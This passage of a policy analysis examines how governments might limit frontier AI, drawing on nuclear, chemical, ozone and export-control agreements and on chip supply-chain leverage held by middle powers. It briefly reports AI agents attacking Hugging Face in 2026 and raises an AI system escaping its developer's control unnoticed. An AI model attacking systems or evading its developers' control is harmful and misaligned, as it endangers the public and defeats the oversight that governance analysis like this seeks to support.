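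The companies also have far more money and knowledge than their regulators. Wilkinson and colleagues compare a December 2025 forecast of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 with the €1 billion that the EU set aside to implement and enforce its AI Act. Regulators mostly rely on companies to report on their own models. Falling trust in science, government and the media also makes it harder to agree on how dangerous a model is, or whether someone has broken a rule.

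A crisis could loosen some of these constraints because doing nothing becomes more harmful and leaders can bypass the usual objections. Wilkinson and colleagues examine three crises to see when this works. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments strengthened the G20, created the Financial Stability Board and adopted stricter capital rules for banks. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It led Britain to centralise its response to cyberattacks but produced little international governance, because no international body had the authority or a plan. Covid-19 did far more damage than WannaCry, but governments argued over its origin, competed for vaccines and built little that would help with the next global threat.

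The table summarises these cases and applies the same conditions to the AI incidents of 2026.

| Condition for lasting reform | Financial crisis | WannaCry | Covid-19 | AI incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major powers suffer alike | Yes | Partly: it spread at random | Partly: global harm, but much blame | No: known targets were mostly American |
| People agree on the cause | Yes | Mostly: a known software flaw | No | Partly: clear for the July attack |
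| Institutions already exist | Yes: central banks and the G20 | In Britain, but not internationally | Partly: the World Health Organization was weak | Partly: testing institutes lack emergency powers |
| Someone has accepted authority to act | Yes | In Britain | No | No: developers mostly decided for themselves |

The most important recommendation is to draft agreements in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues point to the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of powerful greenhouse gases. Its text was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it. An AI agreement could have separate modules for different kinds of crisis, with "red lines" that trigger a particular response when crossed.

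They also want governments to give their testing institutes a formal role in emergencies. New laws would grant emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions, subject to oversight by the courts. Developers would build shutdown switches, and allied institutes would form rapid-response teams. Until governments can inspect models directly, outsiders could watch for unusual behaviour through public interfaces, much as financial regulators monitor markets. Countries would prepare to investigate and attribute incidents jointly, rehearse their responses, and set up private lines of communication. States such as Singapore and Switzerland could provide neutral venues for the negotiations.

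A prepared text would help with the decision rule, because governments could settle who votes, and on what, before anyone panics. But Wilkinson and colleagues say the first draft must already contain the main obligations and, in general terms, how to enforce them. They would leave the harder questions of enforcement and sovereignty until later. Those are the questions that divide Washington and Beijing on frontier AI, so a draft that postpones them might not save much time. Smaller states and independent experts could still write several versions for the two powers to choose from.

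### What the incidents changed

The year's events were an early test of this advice. The US–China dialogue, the White House Accord and the Paris Call all followed within four months of the July attack on Hugging Face, but none created a new power to halt training. The US government had already forced a model off the market in June, using existing export controls.

Governments and companies adopted some of the less demanding items on Chatham House's list. The United States and China agreed to open an incident channel, and developers in Paris promised shutdown switches. On 3 December, according to CNA, the companies in the White House Accord promised to announce, by the end of the year, controls to keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". These controls directly address what went wrong in July, though the companies will operate them themselves.

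The events of 2026 were arguably not a crisis in the sense Wilkinson and colleagues mean. The damage was tiny compared with that of Covid-19 or the financial crisis, and it did not fall on China and the United States alike. So these events do not refute their argument that a disaster could make limits possible.

A disaster could also make agreement less likely. Bessent claimed in November that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, although an American company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He then argued that US laboratories had to stay at the frontier. If a much worse attack led each government to blame the other, both might speed up AI development. Wilkinson and colleagues identify such blame as one reason that Covid-19 produced so little cooperation.

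Timing is also a problem. The June restrictions and OpenAI's training pauses all ended within weeks, so governments would need to have a draft ready and use it quickly. And if the crisis is an irreversible loss of control, a plan for the aftermath will be too late. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best", which seems right.

### Do both sides want to keep control?

A more optimistic view is that the two governments have a strong common interest that their rivalry obscures. Neither would benefit if the other lost control of a powerful AI, since the system could spread across borders or attack targets in both countries. Their leaders have made similar remarks about this risk. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that they should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).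 Trump said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". The United States and the Soviet Union were still bitter rivals when they set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis.

Both governments probably do want to avoid losing control of AI, which helps to explain why the incident channel was the first thing they could agree on. But a government gives up little by sending a warning, whereas it could fall behind if it halted development. Each could sincerely want to avoid losing control and still prefer that the other take the more burdensome precautions.

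Actions that require some sacrifice would be better evidence. As a modest start, the two leaders could publish a written definition of an incident in Miami, with a deadline for reporting one. A stronger sign would be a government using the channel to report an embarrassing failure at one of its own companies before journalists found out. If the two countries tested the same model and published a common danger threshold, they would at least have a basis for deciding when to stop. The most convincing sign would be one government halting a domestic project on safety grounds and letting the other check that it had stopped, and the other then doing the same.

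## Who could block earlier agreements on dangerous technologies?

Under earlier agreements on dangerous technologies, governments could often block a new rule, an inspection or a punishment, but they could rarely stop another country from developing the technology. Much depended on the agreement, because some let an activity continue when governments disagreed and others stopped it.

Most comparisons with AI draw on nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make this comparison. Hatz argues that it is useful even where the technologies differ, because it helps to know why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

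### The Baruch Plan: no veto for violators

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage all nuclear activities dangerous to world security, and license and inspect the rest. A country that ran its own plant for making bomb fuel would have broken the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. This is probably the closest a major power has come to proposing a full veto over the development of a technology.

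Baruch also wanted swift punishment for violators, so he demanded that the permanent members of the Security Council give up their veto in such cases. He told the commission that "the bomb does not wait upon debate," and estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

The demand reversed recent American policy. Wu (1972) explains in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, that Washington had supported the veto when the Charter was negotiated because it refused to let others order American forces into action. The officials and scientists whose report Baruch had built on unanimously opposed adding penalties. They saw the authority as a warning system that would give other countries about a year to respond to a seizure, probably by going to war.

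Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, refused to weaken the veto on any question of peace and security. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that some other delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic". The commission nevertheless adopted a report containing Baruch's main demands on 30 December 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*).

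The plan still needed the Security Council's approval. On 22 June 1948 nine members voted for a resolution endorsing the commission's work, and the Soviet Union and Ukraine (a Soviet republic with its own UN seat) voted against it, according to a U.S. State Department (1948) record. The Soviet vote was a veto, and it defeated a plan that would have limited the veto power. The Council instead forwarded the commission's reports to the General Assembly through the UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 52* (1948), which passed nine to none with the same two countries abstaining. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, years earlier than most American estimates, and the talks stopped that November.

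The Baruch Plan's failure only partly supports the claim in ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. Kihss reports that Gromyko accepted majority voting for the inspectors' day-to-day decisions. Wu thinks Baruch may have missed a chance to bargain over this, because he would accept nothing less than his original proposal.

A compromise on the veto would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan, because the two sides also disagreed about who should act first. The United States would keep its bombs until safeguards were working, and never specified when it would destroy them. The Soviet Union wanted a ban first. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection show that Stalin followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was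 possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that the US administration had given up on international control by mid-1946, and they think that several causes would each have been enough to defeat the plan.

Abolishing the veto also probably wouldn't have achieved much. If the Council had voted to punish the Soviet Union by force, other countries would still have had to fight a great power. Countries willing to do so could have acted without the Council, and the American delegation itself suggested treating some preparations for an atomic attack as grounds for self-defence.

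The United States faces a difficulty with Beijing over AI similar to the one Baruch faced with Moscow. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which concludes that the Soviet Union saw Baruch's plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will not see any AI proposal of that kind as fair. But in 1946, governments owned the technology under negotiation. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies are building AI, so an authority on Baruch's model would have to take over or supervise businesses that already have customers and investors.

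### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: inspections with exemptions

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, was less ambitious. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), though they must negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire such weapons, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

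Under the standard inspection agreement, a country declares its nuclear material. Inspectors then visit the declared sites to measure the material, check the records and install cameras and seals. If they suspect something is missing, they can request a special inspection elsewhere, but they cannot force their way in.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which binds only the countries that accept it. The protocol lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples, sometimes with only two hours' notice if they are already on the site.

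No country has a veto on the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors, which decides most questions by a simple majority. If the Board finds that a country has broken its inspection agreement, it can cut off technical help, report the case to the Security Council, and demand that the country fix the breach, but it can't close a plant. Sanctions or force require a decision by the Council, where the five countries with vetoes are the same five that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons. Each of the five can also block any amendment to the treaty.

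North Korea shows how a country can build a bomb despite this system. In 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused and gave the required three months' notice that it was leaving the NPT. It suspended the withdrawal just before the notice ran out, then left in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Many governments consider the withdrawal invalid (Finke, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026), but their objections did not stop the test.

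India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan have both tested nuclear bombs, and Israel is widely believed to have them. Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s.

The NPT's bargain may be hard to repeat for AI. Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. If that is right, the United States and China may find it easier to agree on limits for everyone else than for themselves.

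*The Coalition* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that non-proliferation limits would leave the leading developers free to continue. MIRI wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, including the superpowers and their companies, so it regards non-proliferation as an incomplete model. It prefers to compare a halt to wartime coalitions, such as the British-Soviet alliance against Nazi Germany. But those allies faced an enemy that was already attacking them, and MIRI concedes that critics could call the AI threat neither clear nor external.

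The technical comparison is stronger, because AI developers need advanced chips as bomb-makers need enriched uranium or plutonium. Belfield thinks the physical scale and cost of frontier training make nuclear institutions a useful model. The comparison fails once an AI model has been trained, because stolen weights, unlike a stolen bomb, can be copied without limit. Hatz cites work by Sastry and colleagues, who find no nuclear equivalent to the release of a trained model's weights.

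An inspection agency for AI would also have to deal with companies directly. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) observes that UN-type organisations are often badly suited to this and strongly opposed to it. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" would have to solve both this problem and the IAEA's weak enforcement.

### The test ban: 44 countries that must all agree

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. They are the countries that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Any one of them can block the treaty by not ratifying it.

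India had already tried to stop the treaty during the negotiations in Geneva, where decisions required consensus. The treaty's supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority, but the treaty still could not enter into force unless India ratified it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it. Of these, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but have not ratified, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023, which brought the number of holdouts to nine.

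The negotiators had a sensible reason for requiring all 44 countries to ratify. A test ban that left out a nuclear power would have let that country keep testing while its rivals could not. But the requirement also gave a veto to every country whose participation mattered, including those least likely to want the treaty.

The treaty has still had some effect. Its preparatory organisation built a worldwide network of sensors, which detected all six of North Korea's tests. In the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, North Korea was the only country that openly carried out nuclear tests. But inspectors have no right to investigate a suspicious explosion on site until the treaty is in force.

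A limit on large training runs, such as the compute ceiling Finke considers, would work somewhat like a test ban. Both prohibit a step that developers use to improve the technology but let them keep what they already have. The main difference is that a nuclear test shakes the ground, so other countries can detect it without permission. Zaidi and Dafoe list this among the reasons AI is harder to verify. An agreement that waited for 44 ratifications would also suit AI poorly, because a six-month delay already matters.

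### The Chemical Weapons Convention: an inspection unless most object

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its members, with no exemption for the great powers. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the country requesting the inspection nor the country to be inspected takes part in the decision.

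Thirty-one members would therefore have to vote to stop an inspection. If only 30 did and the rest abstained, the inspection could still go ahead. Once the test-ban treaty is in force, an on-site inspection will need at least 30 votes in favour from a council of 51. A request with 25 votes in favour, ten against and 16 abstentions would fail.

| | Test-ban treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
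| Size of council | 51 | 41 |
| What members vote on | Whether to approve an inspection | Whether to stop an inspection |
| Votes needed | 30 | 31 |
| If everyone abstains | No inspection | Inspection |

The chemical rule makes it very hard for an accused country and its friends to block an inspection. But the rule is of little use if no member is willing to start the procedure, and none did in the convention's first 28 years. A government that makes an accusation risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. The accused can also protect unrelated secrets during a visit, for example by covering equipment, and may take several days to let inspectors inside.

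Punishing violations is even harder. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. In 2017 Russia vetoed Security Council resolutions that would have extended an international investigation. The next year the convention's members voted to have its secretariat identify those responsible. No country could veto that decision, and it restored the investigation, but the members still had no way to force Syria to stop.

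Private companies make both chemicals and AI, mostly for peaceful purposes. Belfield cites inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence that governments can supervise such an industry. Inspectors in a chemical plant can take samples, and traces of nerve agent are hard to explain away, but a data centre uses the same kinds of chips to train a forbidden model as to run permitted ones. Hatz describes Hickey's argument that future AI agreements will depend on technical ways to tell permitted systems from restricted ones.

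### The Montreal Protocol: a price for staying out

No single country could delay the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It needed 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. It took effect in January 1989, less than a year and a half after countries signed it.

A similar threshold for AI, based on shares of computing power, would keep minor holdouts from delaying a treaty. The United States would still have a veto, because it almost certainly has more than a third of the world's AI computing power, and the other countries could not reach two thirds without it.

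The protocol required members to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside it, and later to stop exporting to them. Countries that stayed out would have lost customers and suppliers, and every country eventually joined. Based on his treaty model, Barrett recommends trade restrictions like these as the remedy for free riding.

Members can also tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and countries don't have to ratify the change. Members first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The new limit binds every member, including those that voted against it, about six months after formal notification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

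This distinction would be useful for AI because training methods improve, and a compute limit that is strict today might be far too loose in two years. If each reduction needed fresh ratifications, any government could keep the old limit by not ratifying. Under the ozone rule, the United States or China would have to accept the new limit or leave the agreement. They might refuse to join on those terms, though according to Finke, no country has ever left the Montreal Protocol.

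Finke sees a similarity between ozone and AI agreements, since countries give up short-term economic benefits under both. He thinks the important difference is speed. Ozone depletion was slow, so governments could agree in 1985 to study the problem and add binding limits two years later. For AI, he would set limits first and the conditions for relaxing them later. Industry was also easier to persuade in the ozone case because chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes, whereas a company that stops training frontier models has no obvious substitute to sell.

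### CoCom: a veto over other countries' exports

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It began work in 1950 and had 17 members by the end, including the United States, Japan and most of NATO. Members agreed on lists of goods they would not sell to communist countries. A company needed an exception to export a listed item, and any member could block an exception for the most sensitive items.

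This was a real veto, because a sale did not go ahead if the members disagreed about it. But the lists of restricted goods also required unanimous agreement, so a country with a profitable export could resist adding it.

CoCom had no treaty or inspectors and relied on each member to police its own companies. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The members closed CoCom in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, still agrees on lists by consensus, but each government decides on its own exports, so one member can approve a sale that another would have refused.

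An export-control group like CoCom for AI chips would have considerable leverage, because the supply chain is concentrated enough for a handful of governments to cut off a buyer. Hatz describes a related proposal, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which member countries would limit what they supply to countries that did not join. She also reports the criticism that such clubs divide the world into haves and have-nots.

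Unlike the milling machines that CoCom restricted, published model weights can be downloaded, so a country without the best chips can still use them. Zaidi and Dafoe stress that AI knowledge is far more public and international than early nuclear technology was. CoCom's members also could not veto technology that another member developed at home. A revived CoCom could slow China's developers, but it would give Japan or the Netherlands no say over a training run in California unless they were willing to withhold supplies from the United States too.

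### Two agreements that followed a crisis

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between Washington and Moscow took about half a day to arrive in readable form. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. It gave neither government a veto over the other's actions, because a message could be ignored, and both continued to build missiles.

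The hotline did not prevent a more substantial agreement. Less than two months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The crisis had frightened both sides. That fear probably led to the hotline, and probably did more than the hotline to bring about the treaty.

Hatz finds support in the AI literature for such measures, which build confidence where formal verification is too difficult. The US–China channel for AI incidents has the same purpose. But in 1962 each leader controlled his country's missiles and knew where they were. A president today might have to ask a company what its AI agents were doing before reassuring anyone.

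The Chernobyl nuclear accident of 26 April 1986 led to two treaties within five months. One requires a country to notify others promptly if an accident could send harmful radiation across its borders, and the other sets out how countries can request and provide help. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects before the accident, which supports Chatham House's advice to prepare texts before a crisis.

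Governments could agree quickly to report nuclear accidents partly because they gave up little. Each country decides for itself whether an accident is serious enough to report, and its neighbours gained no right to close a dangerous reactor. AI agreements could use the same kind of reporting duty. Hatz cites Ortega's advice to define in advance which incidents developers must report.

Secrecy would be easier to maintain with AI. Swedish workers detected the radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident, so Moscow could not hide it for long. Chips emit no radiation, as Sastry and colleagues point out in their comparison with uranium. If an AI system escaped its developer's control without attacking anyone, other countries might never find out.

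### How the earlier agreements measure up

Of the earlier agreements, the Montreal Protocol comes closest to meeting the five conditions for a working veto, judged by how well each agreement controlled its own technology. The Baruch Plan might have met most of the conditions if the great powers had accepted it.

| Agreement | Coverage | Knowledge | Rule for deciding | Enforcement | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
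| Baruch Plan, as proposed | Yes: all dangerous nuclear work | Yes: the authority would run the plants | Mostly: no veto over punishment | Partly: punishing a great power could mean war | Untested |
| NPT and IAEA | Partly: five states exempt, others outside | Mostly: best under the Additional Protocol | Yes: a Board majority can find a breach | Partly: sanctions depend on the Security Council | Mostly: one state has left |
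| Test-ban treaty | No: not in force | Partly: sensors but no inspections | Not yet: 30 of 51 votes to inspect | No | Partly: Russia revoked its ratification |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mostly: nearly all states | Mostly: routine inspections, challenges unused | Yes: 31 of 41 votes to stop an inspection | Partly: weak against a protected state | Mostly: still in force |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes: all states | Mostly: states report their own figures | Yes: a qualified majority can tighten limits | Yes: trade limits on outsiders | Yes: no state has left |
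| CoCom | No: exports, not development | Partly: members policed their own firms | Yes: one refusal stopped a sensitive export | Partly: some firms evaded it | No: it closed in 1994 |
| Hotline and accident treaties | No: warnings only | Partly: states choose what to report | No | No | Mostly: still in use |

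## Could other states hold a veto without the United States and China?

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea supply machines and parts that American AI developers could not replace for years. Many other countries buy a large share of what those developers sell. Together, these middle powers (states other than the United States and China with economic, diplomatic or technical weight in AI) could make frontier development slower and more expensive. They probably couldn't stop the training run that Anthropic has postponed to January, because most of the chips for a run that soon will already be in data centres.

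### From lithography machine to processor

Making an AI processor requires a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. The Dutch government decides who may receive them. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, it blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

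In principle, the Netherlands could also refuse to export a chipmaking machine to Arizona. Allen and Goldston (2025) explain in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey of allied export laws, that an EU country may restrict goods outside the agreed international lists for reasons of public security, as the Netherlands did in 2023 with some older chipmaking machines. The EU cannot impose uniform export controls, so the Dutch government wouldn't need other EU countries' consent, and they couldn't force it to act.

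The machines go to chip factories, and the most important belong to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC had about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in mid-2025, and it makes nearly all of the leading AI processors, including Nvidia's. Taiwan's government could block exports of these processors. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but in late 2025 it still depended on plants in Taiwan to package those chips with memory.

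AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that feed them data quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, sold about four fifths of it in mid-2025, and Micron, an American company, made nearly all the rest. If the South Korean government refused to export this memory, US developers would have to manage with Micron's share.

American companies, led by Nvidia, design most of the finished processors, so Washington controls the last step. On 13 January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

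| Step | Main suppliers | Who could refuse | When a refusal would take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML: all EUV machines | Netherlands | After a year or more, when factories could not expand |
| Fabrication | TSMC: about 70% of contract chipmaking | Taiwan | Within months |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung: about 80% of high-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Within months, once stocks ran out |
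| Processors | Nvidia and other US designers | United States | Within weeks, for foreign buyers |

None of these refusals would switch off a chip that a developer already has. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the life of an AI chip at only a few years. A complete cut-off would therefore eventually leave developers short of working chips, but they could still train larger models in the meantime. A developer that uses a fifth of its chips for training and the rest to serve customers could triple the size of its next training run by moving another two fifths to training. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also came close to GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index with a fairly modest amount of compute, so capping developers' chips would not stop them from building more capable models.

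### What the suppliers would risk

The United States claims authority over many foreign goods that depend on American technology, under its foreign direct product rule. In December 2024 it extended the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any chip of US origin, including chips made with American machines. Allen and Goldston conclude that this definition covers effectively every chip on earth. The same update restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including sales from South Korea.

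The rule lets Washington forbid a sale, but it can't force ASML or SK Hynix to sell to an American company. Washington could respond to a refusal only by retaliating, and it has plenty of ways to do so. ASML's EUV light sources come from San Diego, and TSMC relies on American tools and design software. If the US government withheld these, advanced chip production might stop everywhere. That would slow frontier AI far more than the refusal, but it would also wreck the industries of the countries that started the dispute.

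The supplier states have no equivalent rule, so companies might get around a refusal by moving production abroad. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals sent to South Korea. Some Japanese producers responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. TSMC could try something similar in Arizona, though Taiwan and South Korea restrict the transfer of some technology abroad, which would make this harder. But KEI (2026), a Washington institute that studies the Korean economy, points out that South Korean companies investing in American AI infrastructure are already subject to both countries' export rules. If Seoul and Washington gave them contradictory orders, they could not obey both.

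Military protection may matter more than any of this. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States to deter an attack, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO. Taiwan has the quickest and strongest leverage of the three, but would take the greatest risk by using it. The United States also has leverage over Europe through trade. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) describes European AI policy as shaped by commitments made to avoid higher US tariffs and export controls, including promises to buy large volumes of American AI chips.

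China is less exposed to a refusal because its chipmakers have worked without EUV machines for years. They use the previous generation of machines, which work with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and expose each wafer several times to get finer patterns. This costs more and ruins more chips, but IO+ reports that it is good enough for Huawei's Ascend AI processors. More than 300 of ASML's DUV machines are thought to be running in China.

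Those machines need maintenance, and withholding it may be the Dutch government's best remaining leverage over China. Without ASML's engineers, the share of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A ban on new sales would do less, because two of China's main memory makers have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion. They had good reason to expect a ban, since the Dutch and Japanese governments had announced export controls in 2023 and taken months to enforce them. In June and July of that year, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

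American legislators want to use maintenance as leverage now. The MATCH Act, a bill with sponsors from both parties, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match US restrictions on Chinese chipmakers, including an end to servicing. If they didn't, the United States could impose the restrictions itself. The Dutch government has rejected the bill. Its trade minister told parliament, "We will not simply be told what to do" (quoted in Bakolia, 2026, *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*).

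The dispute is a fair test of how willing the Netherlands is to refuse any customer. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 business to come from China, or roughly €9 billion based on its sales forecast, and the Dutch government is fighting to keep those sales. Much of the rest comes from the factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States that supply the frontier developers, and a Dutch veto over frontier AI would mean giving that up too. The Netherlands also has to consider that China could retaliate by cutting exports of critical raw materials. IO+ reports that under Chinese decrees issued in 2026, a foreign company can face severe penalties for dropping a contract to obey another country's sanctions.

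So far, governments have used these controls to slow one side. A halt would require the suppliers to refuse both the United States and China. Refusing only China would help the United States win the race.

*How can the middle powers avoid getting…*, by the research group Forethought, proposes a different use for the same leverage. Allied states would keep supplying the United States in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models, and threaten to sell chips and equipment to China if the United States cut them off. Forethought admits that the threat is far outside current politics. The plan may well suit the allies better than refusing to supply the United States, but it would speed up frontier development. However, Forethought also suggests that the allies demand a pause if the United States is heading for total dominance, and expects that the United States might refuse.

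### A price for entering the market

Governments could buy less from the developers as well as sell less to them. Macron has suggested requiring companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call before entering a market, and two American writers have made a more detailed proposal.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr published a proposal in October 2026, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises. Under it, countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would open their combined markets only to companies that met common safety requirements, including mandatory tests before release and independent audits. The governments would share testing facilities and set up a common system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want them to agree on an agenda, with red lines for frontier development, before the AI summit in Geneva in June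 2027.

Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, might each lose roughly 25% to 34% of their revenue by staying out of the countries that LaForge and Orr name. Alphabet earned about 51% of its revenue outside the United States in 2024, and Microsoft earned about 49% in the year to June 2025. Neither company breaks this down finely enough to isolate those countries, so the estimate assumes that they account for between half and two thirds of foreign revenue. The estimate fits the countries' share of the world economy, which is a little under 30%.

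The estimate is rough, because most of that revenue comes from advertising, cloud services and office software. The group's share of AI revenue alone could be higher. Anthropic said in 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. But consumers bring in much less revenue than large business customers, so the foreign share of revenue may be lower than the foreign share of use.

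A sales ban that cost a company a quarter to a third of its revenue would hurt, but training would remain legal, and the ban would affect it through the budget. For a company whose revenue doubles every year, a 30% loss is a setback of about six months, and less if it is growing faster. Investors might also fund the next model anyway, particularly if they expected the ban to be temporary.

The better argument for market conditions is that most companies would probably accept them, since an audit costs far less than 30% of revenue. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, is sceptical of these states' attempts to influence frontier development, but he concedes that developers could not feasibly build wholly separate products for these countries' markets. A test required in Japan or the EU could therefore also improve the model Americans use. The EU can already keep a risky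 model off its own market, so LaForge and Orr's plan would mainly add a larger market and a common standard.

The governments could go beyond requiring tests and refuse to buy from any company that trained a model above an agreed limit, even if the company kept the model to itself. Their condition would then cover development as well as sales, and it would be much harder to get companies to accept. A developer that expected its next model to be worth more than all its present sales would rather lose these customers than accept the limit.

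A market ban would also hurt the group's own businesses and voters. The June suspension of Anthropic's best models worried European governments because they had come to depend on American technology. With a ban, they would be cutting off their own access, possibly for much longer.

China's developers would lose less from the ban. Alibaba earns most of its revenue at home, and border controls can't stop people from downloading an open model's weights. If the ban kept out only closed American models, customers might switch to Chinese models with fewer safeguards.

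### An agreement that starts without the superpowers

Amadori and colleagues' *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025) proposes a more drastic plan that goes well beyond sales. Other states would start a binding agreement without either superpower and put pressure on both until they joined. Members and newcomers would accept a separate verification framework, for which the paper suggests using articles from a treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

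The agreement would use several kinds of pressure:

1. From the start, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them.
2. If an outsider crossed a red line in AI research, members would tighten the export controls, then add targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation as the research became more dangerous.
3. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and claim a right to defend themselves by force.

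All members would set the penalty for each breach in advance and impose it together. An outsider would then know what to expect and could not easily single out one country for retaliation.

The agreement would not take effect until its signatories represented at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. This would protect the first countries to sign from having to confront a superpower alone. The agreement would also address the free-rider problem in Barrett's model, because outsiders would be penalized for staying out, as they were under the Montreal Protocol.

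The countries that LaForge and Orr name would meet both thresholds, with a little under 30% of the world's population and a similar share of its GDP. Without India, they would still have about a quarter of the GDP but only about 11% of the population. To meet the population threshold, they would then need countries with some 750 million more people, roughly the combined population of Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria. The population threshold therefore gives India something close to a veto over starting the agreement.

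The 20% GDP threshold looks low, because the coalition would be threatening to isolate the United States and China, which together produce over 40% of world output, twice its own share. Carrying out the threat would cut off a large part of each member's trade. Barrett doubted that countries would carry out threats that hurt them this much, and the United States could offer individual members tariff relief or chips to leave. A member that doubted the others would hold out would be tempted to accept first. Heavy penalties for leaving might help, but they would also discourage countries from signing.

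The proposal depends on Amadori and colleagues' assumption that once AI systems automate the main bottlenecks in AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, until the leader can overpower everyone else. Their companion paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, argues that middle powers would then lose their independence even if their ally won and kept control of its AI. It calls relying on such an ally the "Vassal's Wager". On this view, even a ruinous embargo could be worthwhile, but a government that expects AI to remain a competitive industry with several suppliers would find the cost absurd.

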